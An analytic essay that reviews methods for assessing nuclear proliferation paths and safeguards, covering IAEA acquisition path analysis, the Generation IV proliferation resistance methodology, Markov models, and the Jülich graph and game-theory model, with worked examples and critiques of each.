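Estimates of how long a path would take are a weak point of the method. Kim, Renda and Cojazzi (2016) reviewed proposed methods of acquisition path analysis along with historical evidence, and found that such estimates "can be fraught with uncertainty and subject to bias". They warned that these problems could make safeguards less effective and less efficient. If analysts overestimate the time, inspectors may pay too little attention to the path. If they underestimate it, inspectors waste effort that other paths may need.

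Their warning matters even more under the revised procedure, because the coverage goal depends on how long a path would take. Suppose analysts estimate three years for a path but could be wrong by a factor of two. The true time could be anywhere from 18 months to six years, so the path might belong in any of the three categories.

The fourfold gap between Israeli and Iraqi estimates of the French reactor's output suggests that errors of this size are realistic. Even the people running a programme can be badly wrong, as Iraq's leaders were in 1990 about their six-month deadline.

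The agency responds by standardising the estimates. Experts from 13 countries and the European Commission helped it define a model undeclared facility, with standard times for processing a significant quantity of material. They also helped specify the industrial infrastructure, equipment and knowledge a country would need to build and run such facilities. For declared facilities, the agency estimates the time needed for misuse from their technical features.

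Standard times make analysts much less likely to assume that a government they distrust would work faster than others. But if a standard time is wrong, it is wrong for every country, so comparing analyses won't reveal the error. Analysts also still have to judge whether a country has the necessary equipment and knowledge, which it may be hiding. The agency limits this problem by reassessing each state's capabilities in enrichment, reactors and reprocessing at regular intervals.

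Some researchers would like to rely less on expert judgement. *Developing a Tool for Acquisition Path Analysis and Strategy (TAPAS)* argues that a standardised, transparent and reproducible method would help ensure consistency and prevent discrimination. Researchers at Jülich in Germany have developed a formal mathematical version of the analysis. Kim and colleagues say that replacing human judgement with algorithms is contentious and should be assessed on evidence. Pathfinder standardises how judgements about a country lead to an inspection plan, but IAEA staff still make many of those judgements.

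The IAEA reports that the revised procedure has produced "consistent, well documented, and reproducible results". If so, two teams given the same facts about a country should draw up much the same plan, though a trial with separate teams would be stronger evidence of this than the agency's own assurance. Even perfect agreement would not show that the estimated times were right, because analysts could test those only against actual weapons programmes, and there have been few.

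### Countries covered so far

By 30 June 2025, the IAEA had used the refined method to develop or update safeguards approaches for 45 of the 191 states with safeguards agreements in force, up from 30 at the end of 2023. All 45 have an additional protocol, and for each of them the agency has drawn its broader conclusion that all nuclear material remained in peaceful activities. According to the EU, the agency has drawn this conclusion for 75 states in total.

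It makes practical sense to begin with these countries, because the agency has the most information about them and the widest choice of measures, and so the best chance of replacing routine inspections with something cheaper. It is now adapting the method to states that have a protocol but not yet the broader conclusion, and to states with a comprehensive agreement but no protocol. Its 2014 plans for both groups kept the Safeguards Criteria as the primary basis for work at declared facilities. The agency is less able to rule out hidden nuclear work in these two groups, so it has so far tried the refined method in the easier cases.

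The plans guide a large amount of work. In 2025 the agency carried out nearly 3,000 field verifications and acquired more than 2,800 commercial satellite images (Xinhua, *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility*, 2026). The verifications were spread very unevenly across 191 states, with an average of about 16 each. As of mid-2025, 99 states with little or no nuclear material had a small quantities protocol, which suspends many of the usual procedures. Thirteen of these protocols still used an old text that suspends the agency's right to carry out verification in the country. For those states, the IAEA can no longer draw any safeguards conclusion.

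## Path analysis for reactors that have not been built

Analysts who study a country's paths to weapons material can start from its existing plants. The designers of a new type of reactor have no plant to tour, staff to interview or incidents to learn from. They still have good reason to look for diversion paths early, because changing a drawing costs far less than changing a finished building.

The Generation IV International Forum, a group of countries that cooperate on advanced reactors, set up a working group in December 2002 to develop a method for this. The group first released it for general use in 2006. The current version is the Generation IV International Forum's *Evaluation Methodology for Proliferation Resistance and Physical Protection* (2011). Proliferation resistance is whatever makes it harder for the state that hosts a nuclear system to use it for weapons, whether by diverting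 material, producing it secretly or misusing the technology. (A parallel part of the method deals with theft and sabotage by outsiders.)

Studies in 1980 had already concluded that no technical arrangement would stop a state determined to get a weapon. The Forum therefore aimed to make its reactors "the least desirable route" to weapons material.

### From a threat to a list of paths

Analysts begin by defining the threat, which means the state's aims, capabilities and strategy. The state might secretly divert declared material or misuse a declared plant, do either openly, or copy declared equipment in a hidden plant. Analysts don't estimate how likely the state is to try any of these, so every result assumes that it makes the attempt.

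The IAEA also leaves out intention when it analyses a country, but it can assess that country's actual capabilities. For a reactor that has not been built, analysts choose the capabilities of an imagined state, so two teams that imagine different states may rank the same two reactors differently. The Generation IV International Forum suggests a standard set of reference threats to make evaluations easier to compare.

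The analysts next divide the system into elements, such as a facility or a transport link, and look in each for targets, which can be materials, equipment or processes. They build paths from segments, each an action involving a target. A full path consists of acquiring material, processing it and then making a weapon, but most evaluations do not need to examine the last stage in detail.

Analysts identify segments inside the declared system by going through the targets one by one. Segments outside it, such as work in a hidden plant, have no design documents, and the Forum expects analysts to "creatively search" for ways to connect them to the rest. The list therefore depends partly on the description of the system and partly on the analysts' imagination.

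As analysts add detail, the number of paths grows quickly, so they group similar paths and study one from each group. This saves a lot of work, but the chosen path may differ from the others in a detail that matters. The Forum says a comprehensive analysis needs a structured way to generate paths, but leaves the choice of technique to the analysts.

An early design often has no safeguards plan. Analysts can then set a detection probability for each segment as a performance objective. This probability is a target for the people who will design the safeguards, though a reader could easily mistake it for a prediction.

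### Six measures and no total

The analysts then estimate six measures for each path:

| Measure | What it describes |
|---|---|
| Technical difficulty | The skill and handling capability the state needs to overcome the barriers |
| Cost | The money and staff the state needs |
| Time | The minimum time the state needs to overcome the barriers |
| Fissile material type | How useful the material would be in a nuclear explosive |
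| Detection probability | The cumulative chance that someone detects a segment or the whole path |
| Detection resource efficiency | How efficiently inspectors can use staff, equipment and money to safeguard the system |

The first four depend mainly on the design, while the last two also depend on the inspections. Analysts judge the material type for the path as a whole, but estimate the other five for each segment and then combine the results. Researchers later reused three of the six when they put acquisition path analysis into mathematical form.

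The Forum does not add the measures up. The IAEA's *INPRO Collaborative Project* (2012), which tested a related method, explains that neither method produces a single grade because evaluators should explicitly consider strengths and weaknesses under each criterion. If the best path through one reactor takes six months and carries a 90 per cent chance of detection, while the best path through another takes five years and carries a 30 per cent chance, which reactor is more resistant depends on whether the state worries more about delay or discovery. Any formula for a total score would have to assign weights to the two, and the 1978 handbook shows how arbitrary such weights can be. Designers also need the separate results because a path that is too quick needs a different fix from one that is too easy to hide.

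The disadvantage is that the analysis may not show which design is best. If each design does better on some measures, someone still has to decide which measures matter most.

### A test on recycled reactor fuel

The IAEA project, PRADA, ran from 2008 to 2010 under South Korean leadership, with participants from Canada, China, the United States and the European Commission. It studied a fuel cycle called DUPIC, in which a plant would turn spent fuel from pressurised-water reactors into new fuel for CANDU reactors, using only heat and mechanical treatment and never separating the plutonium. The fuel plant existed only as a concept, but for the reactor the team could use data from a working CANDU station at Wolsong in South Korea.

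The team imagined an industrialised state without nuclear weapons that had accepted both a comprehensive agreement and an additional protocol. This state wanted to secretly obtain at least one significant quantity a year. The team went through the fuel cycle and listed eight kinds of target and 15 points where diversion could occur. It excluded four of the points and all paths that relied on enriching diverted uranium. It analysed only one of the remaining paths in detail, which started from fresh fuel stored at the reactor.

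Under the project's own standard, an analysis should cover every possible target and path. The team openly covered far fewer, because it was testing a procedure and did not claim to have assessed the whole fuel cycle. The result shows that analysts can carry out the procedure on one path, but it is much weaker evidence that they could do so for hundreds.

The team judged the barriers against five requirements from INPRO, the IAEA's programme on future nuclear systems. The first three concern the state's commitments, how unattractive the material and technology are, and how difficult and detectable diversion would be. The fourth is that the barriers be multiple and robust, and the fifth is that their cost be reasonable. Evaluators rate many features on a scale from very weak to very strong.

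One of these features is the number of items that make up a significant quantity. Between 10 and 50 items is a moderate barrier, and between 50 and 100 is a strong one. The team calculated that a state would need about 49 fresh fuel bundles or 54 spent ones, which puts the two in different classes even though needing five more bundles would do little to deter a state. The team asked for a better explanation of these limits. The IAEA gives no relative weights for the ratings and largely leaves experts to judge whether a barrier is good enough.

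For the fourth requirement, the team split the path into seven segments and listed the barriers at each. It concluded that robustness is "an integrated function of the whole" and does not depend on the number of barriers or their individual characteristics. The test of robustness is whether inspectors could meet their safeguards goals, and with what confidence.

One good reason for this conclusion is that the host state has unrestricted access to the plant and to the machines built to handle the fuel, so heavy or radioactive material is a minor obstacle unless somebody is watching it. Another is that the barriers interact. Strong radiation makes material harder to handle but easier for instruments to detect, so an evaluator who counted radiation as two barriers would be counting one property twice. Multiplying detection probabilities for steps that are not independent is the same mistake.

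This conclusion led the team to ask why designers should make the material unattractive if resistance depends on meeting the safeguards goals. Its answer was that a state also considers how long a path would take and what it would cost. Britain's National Nuclear Laboratory (2019), by contrast, gives no credit for safeguards when it compares designs, although it expects them always to apply in practice. That keeps assumptions about future inspections out of the comparison, but by PRADA's reasoning it also leaves out much of what makes a barrier robust.

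The two international methods also differ in which facilities they cover. INPRO evaluates declared facilities and excludes hidden ones, even those a state would need to complete a path. The Forum's method includes hidden plants that process diverted material or copy declared equipment. Neither would cover a programme as separate as Iraq's. That is reasonable for methods that compare reactor designs, because no reactor design could have prevented that programme.

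### Diversion and detection as competing rates

*A Markov Model Approach to Proliferation-Resistance Assessment of Nuclear Energy Systems* (Yue, Cheng and Bari, 2008) is more quantitative. In a Markov model, a system moves between states at given rates. Here a diversion attempt moves through the stages of the fuel cycle, and at each stage it can progress, fail for technical reasons or be caught.

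Jankovsky, Aldemir and colleagues (2014), in *A Software Package for the Assessment of Proliferation Resistance*, describe how the resulting software, PRCALC, handles detection. Each safeguard has a typical time in which inspectors would notice an anomaly and confirm that it was not a false alarm. The detection rate for a stage is the sum of the inverse times:

r = 1/T₁ + 1/T₂ + … + 1/Tₙ

Suppose that a stage has two safeguards, with detection times of 10 and 15 weeks. The combined rate is 1/10 + 1/15 = 1/6 per week, so detection takes six weeks on average. If the state needs 12 weeks on average to finish the stage, its own rate is 1/12 per week. Ignoring technical failure, the chance that detection comes first is

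P = (1/6) / (1/6 + 1/12) = 2/3

A state that works faster is less likely to be caught at that stage, at least until its larger removals become easier to notice. The constant rates are a simplification that suits inspections at random times better than an annual stocktake, whose date the state knows.

Jankovsky and colleagues applied the software to a hypothetical sodium-cooled reactor with its own reprocessing plant. They chose seven targets, four possible diversion rates for each (including zero) and four safeguards conditions. One condition had all the safeguards, and each of the other three left out one category of safeguards, as if the state had bypassed it. This gives 4⁷ × 4 = 65,536 combinations, or 65,532 without the four in which nobody diverts anything. A computer then grouped scenarios with similar results into four clusters. The table shows the average results for each cluster.

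| Cluster | Detection probability | Time needed (weeks) | Success probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98.0% | 756 | 0.2% |
| 2 | 98.4% | 391 | 0.2% |
| 3 | 81.8% | 33 | 3.4% |
| 4 | 49.3% | 31 | 9.6% |

All the scenarios in the fourth cluster lacked physical inventory verification, in which inspectors check the material itself against the records. In this imaginary system, that safeguard mattered more than surveillance or seals. Designers can use this kind of result to identify the safeguard they most need to protect.

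The state's low chance of success in the fourth cluster depends heavily on an assumption about its competence. Detection stops 49.3 per cent of the attempts and 9.6 per cent succeed, so the remaining 41 per cent must fail for technical reasons. A more skilled state would succeed in some of those attempts.

Clustering has an advantage over the cut-off in the 1978 method because it leaves every scenario available for inspection. But the software gives all the scenarios equal weight, whether or not any state would try them. Like the 1978 list of paths, the set includes only combinations of what the analysts chose to consider, so it would miss any scenario involving an eighth target that they had left out.

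### The National Research Council's assessment

Two parts of the US Department of Energy asked the National Academy of Sciences how useful such methods were to decision makers. The National Research Council responded with *Improving the Assessment of the Proliferation Risk of Nuclear Fuel Cycles* (2013). Its committee reviewed six methods, including the Forum's, but chose not to review INPRO, which was still unfinished.

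The committee considered the general approach sound and the usual measures reasonable. It mainly objected that the scores come from experts, but the process of combining them can look like an objective model. Even figures that seem purely technical involve judgement. For example, some experts consider material too radioactive to steal at 100 rem an hour at one metre, while others would set the threshold at 500.

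The committee also found that the methods made poor use of experts. None of the six documented how analysts had selected the experts, and none mentioned including a specialist in probability and decision analysis. Some collected opinions by questionnaire, whereas good practice in other fields is for experts to explain their reasoning in front of colleagues who can challenge it. Few of the studies tested how much their results depended on their assumptions.

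The results mostly agreed with each other and with accepted opinion, for example that barriers are lowest at enrichment and reprocessing. This agreement could mean that the methods work, or that they only reproduced the opinions experts had put into them. The second explanation is hard to dismiss because the National Research Council reports that policymakers had not learned of any previously unknown problem from these methods.

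A deeper problem is that a motivated state can keep inventing new paths, and because states pursue weapons in secret, there is little data on how they choose a path or how often they succeed. The committee looked at attempts to model an adversary that adapts, including some based on game theory, and found no evidence that any had succeeded in real applications. It recommended that fuel-cycle researchers consider proliferation resistance, which is a property of the system, and not try to estimate proliferation risk, which also depends on the particular state.

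Officials had rarely used the methods. The committee asked widely for examples in US policy and received two, both involving the Forum's method. In one, the government compared future fuel cycles for an international energy initiative but identified no preferred option, because the alternatives had complementary risks and benefits. In the other, analysts found a negligible difference in proliferation resistance between conventional reprocessing and pyroprocessing, a newer technique that South Korea wanted to use on US-origin fuel. The United States used this finding as part of its justification for a stricter policy, which South Korea contested. Officials otherwise preferred to assemble a team of experts for each question, partly because they did not want to rely on a single combined score or feel bound by it.

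The committee thought the methods had some value for comparing fuel cycles, deciding where to place safeguards, teaching, and communicating with other countries. But it opposed a new or larger research programme, and suggested basing early decisions on a short list of high-level questions.

### How practitioners responded

According to the National Research Council, a group of practitioners reviewed the committee's assessment of the methods before publication, and Robert Bari, a co-chair of the Forum's working group, gave the committee a presentation. The working group does not seem to have published a point-by-point reply.

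The group had already largely conceded the problem with expert judgement. In 2011 the Generation IV International Forum warned that informal consultation of experts often gives "demonstrably biased or otherwise flawed answers", and it added a formal procedure. The committee judged this insufficient because analysts could still collect opinions on a survey form. The committee was perhaps a little harsh about uncertainty. It said the method as practised could not quantify uncertainty, yet the model by Yue and colleagues dealt with both uncertainty and false alarms.

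A year later, *Status of the Gen-IV Proliferation Resistance and Physical Protection (PRPP) Evaluation Methodology* (2014) called the method "mature, generic, and comprehensive" and noted that several groups outside the Forum had chosen to use it. Their choice is better evidence against the criticism that the method goes unused than against the criticism that it is subjective, since groups may adopt a method that isn't reliable.

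### Current uses

These methods now serve mainly as design aids. The Forum's working group has used its approach to make recommendations for the six reactor types the Forum is developing. Researchers also study the proliferation resistance of smaller reactors. *Evaluation for proliferation resistance of small and medium modular LWRs* (Mitsuboshi and Sagara, 2025) does this for a new type of uranium fuel.

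These evaluations have had less success as a condition for a licence. In 2010 the American Physical Society asked the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission to require a proliferation assessment from anyone applying to build an enrichment or reprocessing plant. The commission refused in *Nuclear Proliferation Assessment in Licensing Process for Enrichment or Reprocessing Facilities* (2013), mainly because companies lack the intelligence information needed for a meaningful assessment. This is a strong objection to asking a company to assess proliferation risk, but a weaker one to asking it to evaluate proliferation resistance, which depends mostly on technical details that the company knows better than anyone.

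South Korea is preparing for small reactors and new storage for spent fuel, and its regulators want designers to plan for safeguards from the start. Jeong and Lee's *Comparative Analysis of Acquisition/Diversion Path Analysis Methodologies for Safeguards-by-Design Implementation* compares PRADA and the Forum's method with a Korean method, which has a prototype program that generates paths automatically. The program combines much the same attributes as the 1978 handbook. Jeong and Lee accept that all these approaches are subjective because they depend on expert judgement and assumed scenarios. They recommend using the Korean method's results for relative comparisons, such as finding the most vulnerable path within a facility, and want better methods for evaluating a whole country.

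## A mathematical version: paths as a graph, inspection as a game

Most of the methods described so far rely on people to find the paths and judge how much inspection each one needs. Clemens Listner, Morton Canty, Irmgard Niemeyer, Arnold Rezniczek and Gotthard Stein turned both tasks into calculations. Three of them worked at Forschungszentrum Jülich, a German research centre, and the German government sponsored the work as part of its support for IAEA safeguards. The five researchers wanted an analysis that a second analyst could repeat with the same result, so that inspectors could treat countries differently without discriminating against any of them.

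*Quantifying Detection Probabilities for Proliferation Activities in Undeclared Facilities*, by Listner, Canty and colleagues, describes a method with three stages. Analysts first draw a network of everything a country could do to get weapons-usable material. A program then extracts every path through the network. Finally, the analysts treat inspection as a game between the country and the inspectorate, and calculate which inspections would give the country a reason to comply.

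### The fuel cycle as a graph

In mathematics, a graph is a set of points, or nodes, joined by lines, or edges. In the Jülich method, each node is a form of nuclear material, such as natural uranium or irradiated fuel. Each edge is a process that leads from one form to another, and the processes come from the IAEA's physical model. There are four kinds of edge:

- diversion from a declared facility
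- undeclared import
- misuse of a declared facility
- processing in a clandestine facility

Every path starts from an artificial node called "Origin". The first edge is a diversion or an undeclared import, which gives the state its starting material. Any further edges are misuse or clandestine processing, and the path ends when the state has material it could use in a weapon.

Analysts adapt the general graph to a country by deleting edges. If the country has no declared enrichment plant, they delete every edge for misusing one. They always keep the edges for clandestine enrichment, because any country might build a secret plant. So every country's graph includes a programme like Iraq's, which the IAEA's analysis in the 1980s excluded.

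Experts then grade each remaining edge for technical difficulty, time and cost, which are three of the Generation IV International Forum's six measures. The grades run from 0 (very attractive to the state) to 3 (very unattractive), and the weight of the edge is their mean:

w = (difficulty + time + cost) / 3

The length of a path is the sum of its weights, so a short path is attractive. The program finds the paths with a depth-first search. It follows edges from Origin until it reaches weapons-usable material or a dead end, then goes back to the last junction with an untried edge and continues from there. It never visits the same form of material twice on one path, so the search always ends. The program keeps long paths as well as short ones because a state might choose a difficult path that inspectors neglect.

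Taking the mean lets low grades offset a high one. A step that is extremely difficult but quick and cheap (grades 3, 0 and 0) has a weight of 1, while a step graded 2 on all three has a weight of 2. A country without the necessary skills might manage only the second step, yet the method ranks the first as more attractive.

A slower path always gets a worse time grade, even if the state would accept delay to keep its work secret. *Systems Approach to Arms Control Verification* (Allen, Dreicer and colleagues, 2015) points out, for example, that a state cheating on a treaty between nuclear-armed states might prefer to build up a hidden stockpile slowly.

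### Payoffs for the state and the inspectorate

Game theory deals with decisions whose results depend on what somebody else decides. Here the state can comply or follow any one of the paths. The inspectorate can choose any combination of technical objectives it can afford, and it may or may not raise an alarm. The table gives the payoffs, with the state's first.

| | No alarm | Alarm |
|---|---|---|
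| State complies | 0, 0 | −f, −e |
| State follows a path | d, −c | −b, −a |

The state most wants to succeed, and would rather comply quietly than face a false alarm. Its worst outcome is getting caught. The inspectorate's best outcome is compliance without an alarm, followed by a false alarm, a detected violation and an undetected one. Analysts can choose any numbers that respect these two orders, except for d, which they calculate from the graph:

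d = l₁ / l

Here l is the length of the path and l₁ is the length of the shortest path. The shortest path therefore has d = 1, and a path twice as long has d = 0.5.

The non-detection probability for a path, β, is the product of the values for its steps:

β = β₁ × β₂ × … × βₙ

If several technical objectives cover the same step, the formula multiplies their values too. The state's expected payoff from the path is

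dβ − b(1 − β)

and its payoff from complying is −fα, where α is the probability of a false alarm. If there are no false alarms, complying is worth 0, and the path pays only if β is greater than b / (b + d).

The program looks for a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies in which neither side could do better by changing only its own strategy. A strategy can be mixed, meaning the player chooses at random among several options with set probabilities.

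The inspectorate's expected payoff if the state follows a path is −cβ − a(1 − β). Listner and colleagues set c to 1 and define the inspections' effectiveness as 100 per cent plus the inspectorate's payoff at equilibrium. Effectiveness is 100 per cent if the state complies and there are no false alarms, and zero if the state follows a path with no chance of detection. Intermediate values are hard to interpret because they depend on a as well as β. If β is 0.8, inspectors miss the violation 80 per cent of the time, but effectiveness is 10 per cent when a is 0.5 and 18 per cent when a is 0.1.

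The payoffs do not include inspection costs. Instead, the program gives the inspectorate a small budget and raises it until the state complies. If inspectors gained by saving money, they would have a reason to inspect less whenever the state complied, which would then give the state a reason to cheat.

### An example with one reactor

An imaginary country has a declared reactor and no other nuclear plants. It could take spent fuel from the reactor and secretly separate the plutonium. It could also import uranium secretly, irradiate it in the reactor and separate the plutonium.

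| Step | Kind of edge | Difficulty, time, cost | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take spent fuel | Diversion | 1, 1, 1 | 1 |
| Import uranium | Undeclared import | 2, 1, 0 | 1 |
| Irradiate the uranium | Misuse | 2, 3, 1 | 2 |
| Separate plutonium | Clandestine processing | 2, 2, 2 | 2 |

The spent-fuel path has a length of 3 and the import path a length of 5, so their values of d are 1 and 0.6. Let b be 2, and assume there are no false alarms. The state no longer gains from taking the spent-fuel path once β falls below 2/3, so a detection probability of just over one third is enough to deter it. For the import path, the threshold for β is 2/2.6, or about 0.77.

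At first, inspectors look only for secret reprocessing and have a 0.8 chance of missing it. The state's expected payoff is 0.8 − 2 × 0.2 = 0.4 from the spent-fuel path and 0.6 × 0.8 − 2 × 0.2 = 0.08 from the import path, so it chooses the spent-fuel path.

The inspectors respond by checking the spent fuel, with a 0.5 chance of missing a diversion. This reduces β for the spent-fuel path to 0.4 and the state's payoff to −0.8. But the import path still has a payoff of 0.08, so the state switches to it. An inspectorate that covers only the most attractive path may move the violation to another path.

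To deter the state from both paths, inspectors could also check how it uses the reactor. If they have a 0.7 chance of missing misuse, β for the import path falls to 0.56 and the payoff becomes negative. If they can do only one of the two checks, they can pick one at random with equal probability. The average β is then 0.6 for the spent-fuel path and 0.68 for the import path, both low enough to deter the state. This works only if the state cannot find out in advance which check is coming.

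Inspectors could also get better at finding secret reprocessing, which both paths require. If they reduced their chance of missing it from 0.8 to 0.6, neither path would be worth taking, even without the other checks.

### Two countries and one assumption

The group published a larger test in the ESARDA Bulletin (2014), the journal of a European association for safeguards research. It compared two imaginary countries with advanced nuclear industries and similar capabilities. State A had an additional protocol and the IAEA's broader conclusion, while State B had neither.

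| | State A | State B |
|---|---|---|
| Paths found | 1,041 | 814 |
| Possible inspection activities | 16 | 18 |
| Cost of all the activities | €5.9 million | €6.6 million |
| Assumed chance of detecting clandestine processing | 95% | 20% |
| Budget needed for compliance | €0.8 million | No budget was enough |

In State A, the inspectorate's equilibrium strategy was to choose at random among seven combinations of activities, each costing less than €800,000. Five included a check for diversion of the reactor fuel that was already suitable for weapons. In State B, the inspectorate used every available measure, but the state still followed a path to highly enriched uranium, mainly through clandestine plants.

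Listner and colleagues compared the €800,000 with an actual budget of €5.7 million and concluded that inspectors could work much more efficiently in a country like State A. They also concluded that being able to detect undeclared processing is crucial. Both conclusions depend heavily on the assumed detection probabilities of 95 and 20 per cent.

The reasoning behind the 95 per cent figure is weak. The group started from the IAEA's conclusion that all nuclear material in such a country is in peaceful use, and allowed a 5 per cent chance that it was wrong. But the chance that a favourable conclusion is wrong differs from the chance that inspectors would miss a secret plant. If one country in 20 had a secret plant and inspectors never found any, favourable conclusions about each of the 20 would still be right 95 per cent of the time.

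Under the recommended strategy, the inspectorate also searches for undeclared processing at most 32 per cent of the time, because only one of the seven combinations includes such a search and no combination is chosen more often than that. Even if a search has a 95 per cent chance of success, the overall chance of detecting undeclared processing would be about 30 per cent at most. That may be enough to deter a state that greatly fears getting caught, but readers cannot check this because the article does not give the payoffs it used.

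### A country with 2,060 paths

The group worked out the payoffs more explicitly in *Acquisition Path Analysis Quantified*, a 2015 article in the Journal of Nuclear Materials Management. Its test case was another imaginary country, with a complex civil nuclear industry that included declared enrichment and reprocessing. The program found 2,060 paths, and the group selected 21 for the game. The table shows six of these, with the detection probability that would deter the state from taking each.

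| Rank | Path | Length | d | Detection target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Import weapons-usable enriched uranium | 2.33 | 1.00 | 90% |
| 5 | Divert low-enriched uranium and misuse the declared enrichment plant | 3.00 | 0.78 | 88% |
| 8 | Divert irradiated fuel and misuse the declared reprocessing plant | 3.67 | 0.64 | 85% |
| 14 | Divert enrichment feed and enrich it in a clandestine plant | 4.33 | 0.54 | 83% |
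| 125 | Divert uranium resources and process them in three clandestine steps | 6.00 | 0.39 | 78% |
| 1,509 | Eight steps, four of them clandestine | 12.00 | 0.19 | 64% |

The path ranked 125th most resembles what Iraq did in the 1980s, since almost all the work takes place outside declared facilities. An analyst who read only the first hundred paths would have missed it. The program found it easily, which is an advantage over a team that stops when it runs out of time or patience.

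The import path has the highest detection target, 90 per cent, and only one step at which inspectors can meet it. On the eight-step path, they can reach the 64 per cent target with only about a 12 per cent chance of detecting each step, if the chances are independent. Yet undeclared import is one of the activities for which nobody had a model of detection probability.

The group ran the game with several detection probabilities for clandestine activity, because earlier studies had shown that the results depended strongly on this number. The game also covered only 21 of the 2,060 paths, about 1 per cent. If the state complies in equilibrium, none of those 21 paths is worth following, but the state might still profit from one of the others.

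Stein, Rezniczek and colleagues later applied the method to a real country, Iran, in *Acquisition Path Analysis Modeling Using the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action* (2016), using the text of the 2015 nuclear agreement and public information about it. They found the model useful and proposed improvements. The study suggests that analysts can fill in the graph without secret information, but it does not test whether the recommended inspections would deter anyone.

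### How much the state fears detection

The 2015 article obtains its detection targets from the formula

target = d / (b + d)

This is the detection probability at which the path is no longer worth taking. To use the formula, the group needed a value for b, the penalty for getting caught. It noted that the IAEA had considered a 90 per cent detection probability sufficient for facilities that could contribute most to a weapons programme. It applied this figure to the most attractive path and worked backwards to b = 1/9.

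The model therefore cannot show that 90 per cent is the right target, because the group used that figure to set the penalty. It can show only what other targets would be consistent with it. A penalty of 1/9 also describes a very determined state, which values success nine times as much as it fears detection. Other penalties give very different targets:

| Penalty b | Target for the shortest path (d = 1) | Target for the path at rank 1,509 (d = 0.19) |
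|---|---|---|
| 1/9 | 90% | 64% |
| 1 | 50% | 16% |
| 2 | 33% | 9% |

The choice of b also affects how inspectors should divide their effort. The long path needs about 70 per cent of the shortest path's detection probability when b = 1/9, but only about 27 per cent when b = 2.

Errors in the experts' grades matter much less than errors in b. Kim and colleagues warned about estimates of completion time, but time is only one of three grades. Raising the time grade by one point for one step of the fifth-ranked path would lengthen the path from 3.00 to 3.33 and lower its target only from 88 to 86 per cent. Reviewers should therefore spend more time on b than on individual grades, at least when b is as small as 1/9.

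Another problem is that the formula for d measures each path against the shortest one in the same country. If the state in the 2015 test gained a new path with a length of 1, the value of d for the path at rank 14 would fall from 0.54 to 0.23. Its target would fall from 83 to 68 per cent, although nothing about that path had changed. Every country's shortest path has d = 1, however difficult it is, so a country that would need many years to make weapons-usable material gets the same 90 per cent target for that path as one that could do so in months. The IAEA's current procedure avoids this by setting lower coverage goals for paths that take longer.

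The game also relies on assumptions about what a state wants. As with rankings of paths, applying the same assumptions to every state avoids discrimination but misjudges some governments. Listner and colleagues call their definition of rationality very limited because it requires only that both sides care about risks and benefits. However, the detection targets depend on exactly how the state weighs those risks and benefits.

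Analysts can also use the targets without solving the game, by choosing technical objectives themselves until every path meets its target, much as IAEA staff do with the Pathfinder software that Vincze and colleagues describe. The 2015 article describes the underlying philosophy as the same in both versions. According to the article, choosing objectives by hand gives analysts more flexibility but makes their results harder for others to reproduce.

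### Four ways to estimate what inspectors would miss

For declared facilities, analysts can calculate non-detection probabilities from sampling plans and measurement errors. This is much harder for clandestine plants, because they could be anywhere in the country, signs of a secret import could be anywhere in the world, and it isn't clear which signs would matter. Many analysts had considered the task impossible. Listner and colleagues argued that the IAEA needs estimates anyway, because without them it cannot justify spending money on the search for secret plants instead of on inspections with a known effect. They proposed four approaches as a basis for discussion.

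The simplest approach is analogy. If inspectors apply every available measure at a declared facility, the detection probability is about 90 per cent. The analogy approach assumes the same figure for undeclared facilities when the IAEA applies every measure suited to finding them, such as studying open sources. If it applies only half of them, the detection probability falls to 45 per cent. Listner and colleagues acknowledge that these numbers are practically impossible to validate. The linear scaling also contradicts the rest of their model, which multiplies non-detection probabilities. Under that rule, two independent halves that each had a 45 per cent chance of detection would together have about a 70 per cent chance, not 90.

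The Bayesian approach models how analysts weigh evidence. They start with a prior probability that the state is carrying out some activity, such as secret reprocessing, and update it when they see signs of the activity. If the updated probability exceeds a threshold, they raise an alarm. The non-detection probability is the chance that the activity takes place without triggering an alarm.

The main weakness is that the results depend heavily on the prior. Suppose that a sign appears 60 per cent of the time if the activity is taking place and 2 per cent of the time if it is not, and that analysts raise an alarm when the probability of the activity reaches 20 per cent. With a prior of 1 per cent, seeing the sign raises the probability to 23 per cent, so analysts raise the alarm and miss only the 40 per cent of cases in which the sign does not appear. With a prior of 0.5 per cent, the same sign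 raises the probability to only 13 per cent, so they never raise the alarm and miss every case.

Listner and colleagues note that fairness would require using the same prior for every state, although this is hardly realistic. They also expect the physical model to provide the probability that a sign appears when an activity is under way, but the model's specificity ratings do not give that probability.

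The frequentist approach counts past cases. The estimated non-detection probability is

β = undetected violations / (undetected violations + detected violations)

Listner and colleagues see the small number of known violations as the main disadvantage. A more serious one is that nobody can count the violations that are still undetected, which is also true of the record of AI incidents. If inspectors have caught three violations and learned of one more afterwards, the estimated share they missed is 25 per cent. If another three remain hidden, the true share is four in seven, or 57 per cent. Old cases may also be a poor guide to current inspections, because the IAEA changed its methods after it failed to detect Iraq's programme.

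The process approach divides the inspectorate's analysis of information into five stages: planning, collecting, processing, analysing and disseminating. Experts estimate the chance of an error at each stage, and the total non-detection probability is

β = 1 − (1 − β₁)(1 − β₂)(1 − β₃)(1 − β₄)(1 − β₅)

If each of the five stages has a 10 per cent chance of losing the evidence, the overall chance of losing it is 41 per cent. The formula can help managers find the stage that most needs improvement. But experts still have to estimate the five error rates, which Listner and colleagues say is difficult for some stages. The formula also assumes that the errors are independent and that no stage can correct an earlier one. In practice, an analyst who notices a gap can ask for more information to be collected.

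The process approach seems the most useful of the four for improving an inspectorate, because managers can observe and test the work that each error rate refers to. None of the four gives a reliable value of β for a secret plant, so analysts should run the game with a wide range of values, as the group did in 2015.

### When detection steps are not independent

The product rule for β assumes that inspectors detect each step independently. As with the IAEA's four-step path, this assumption fails if several steps share a secret building, and the error can be large enough to reverse the result of the game.

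Take three clandestine steps at one hidden site. Inspectors have a 50 per cent chance of learning about the site. If they know about it, they have a 10 per cent chance of missing each step, and if they don't, they have a 90 per cent chance of missing each one. On average they miss each step half the time, so the product rule gives β = 0.5³ = 0.125. To get the correct figure, analysts have to work out the two situations separately:

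β = 0.5 × 0.1³ + 0.5 × 0.9³ = 0.365

The true chance of missing the whole path is almost three times as high. With d = 1 and b = 1/2, the state no longer gains from the path once β falls below 1/3. The product rule therefore implies that the state will comply, even though it would still gain from the path.

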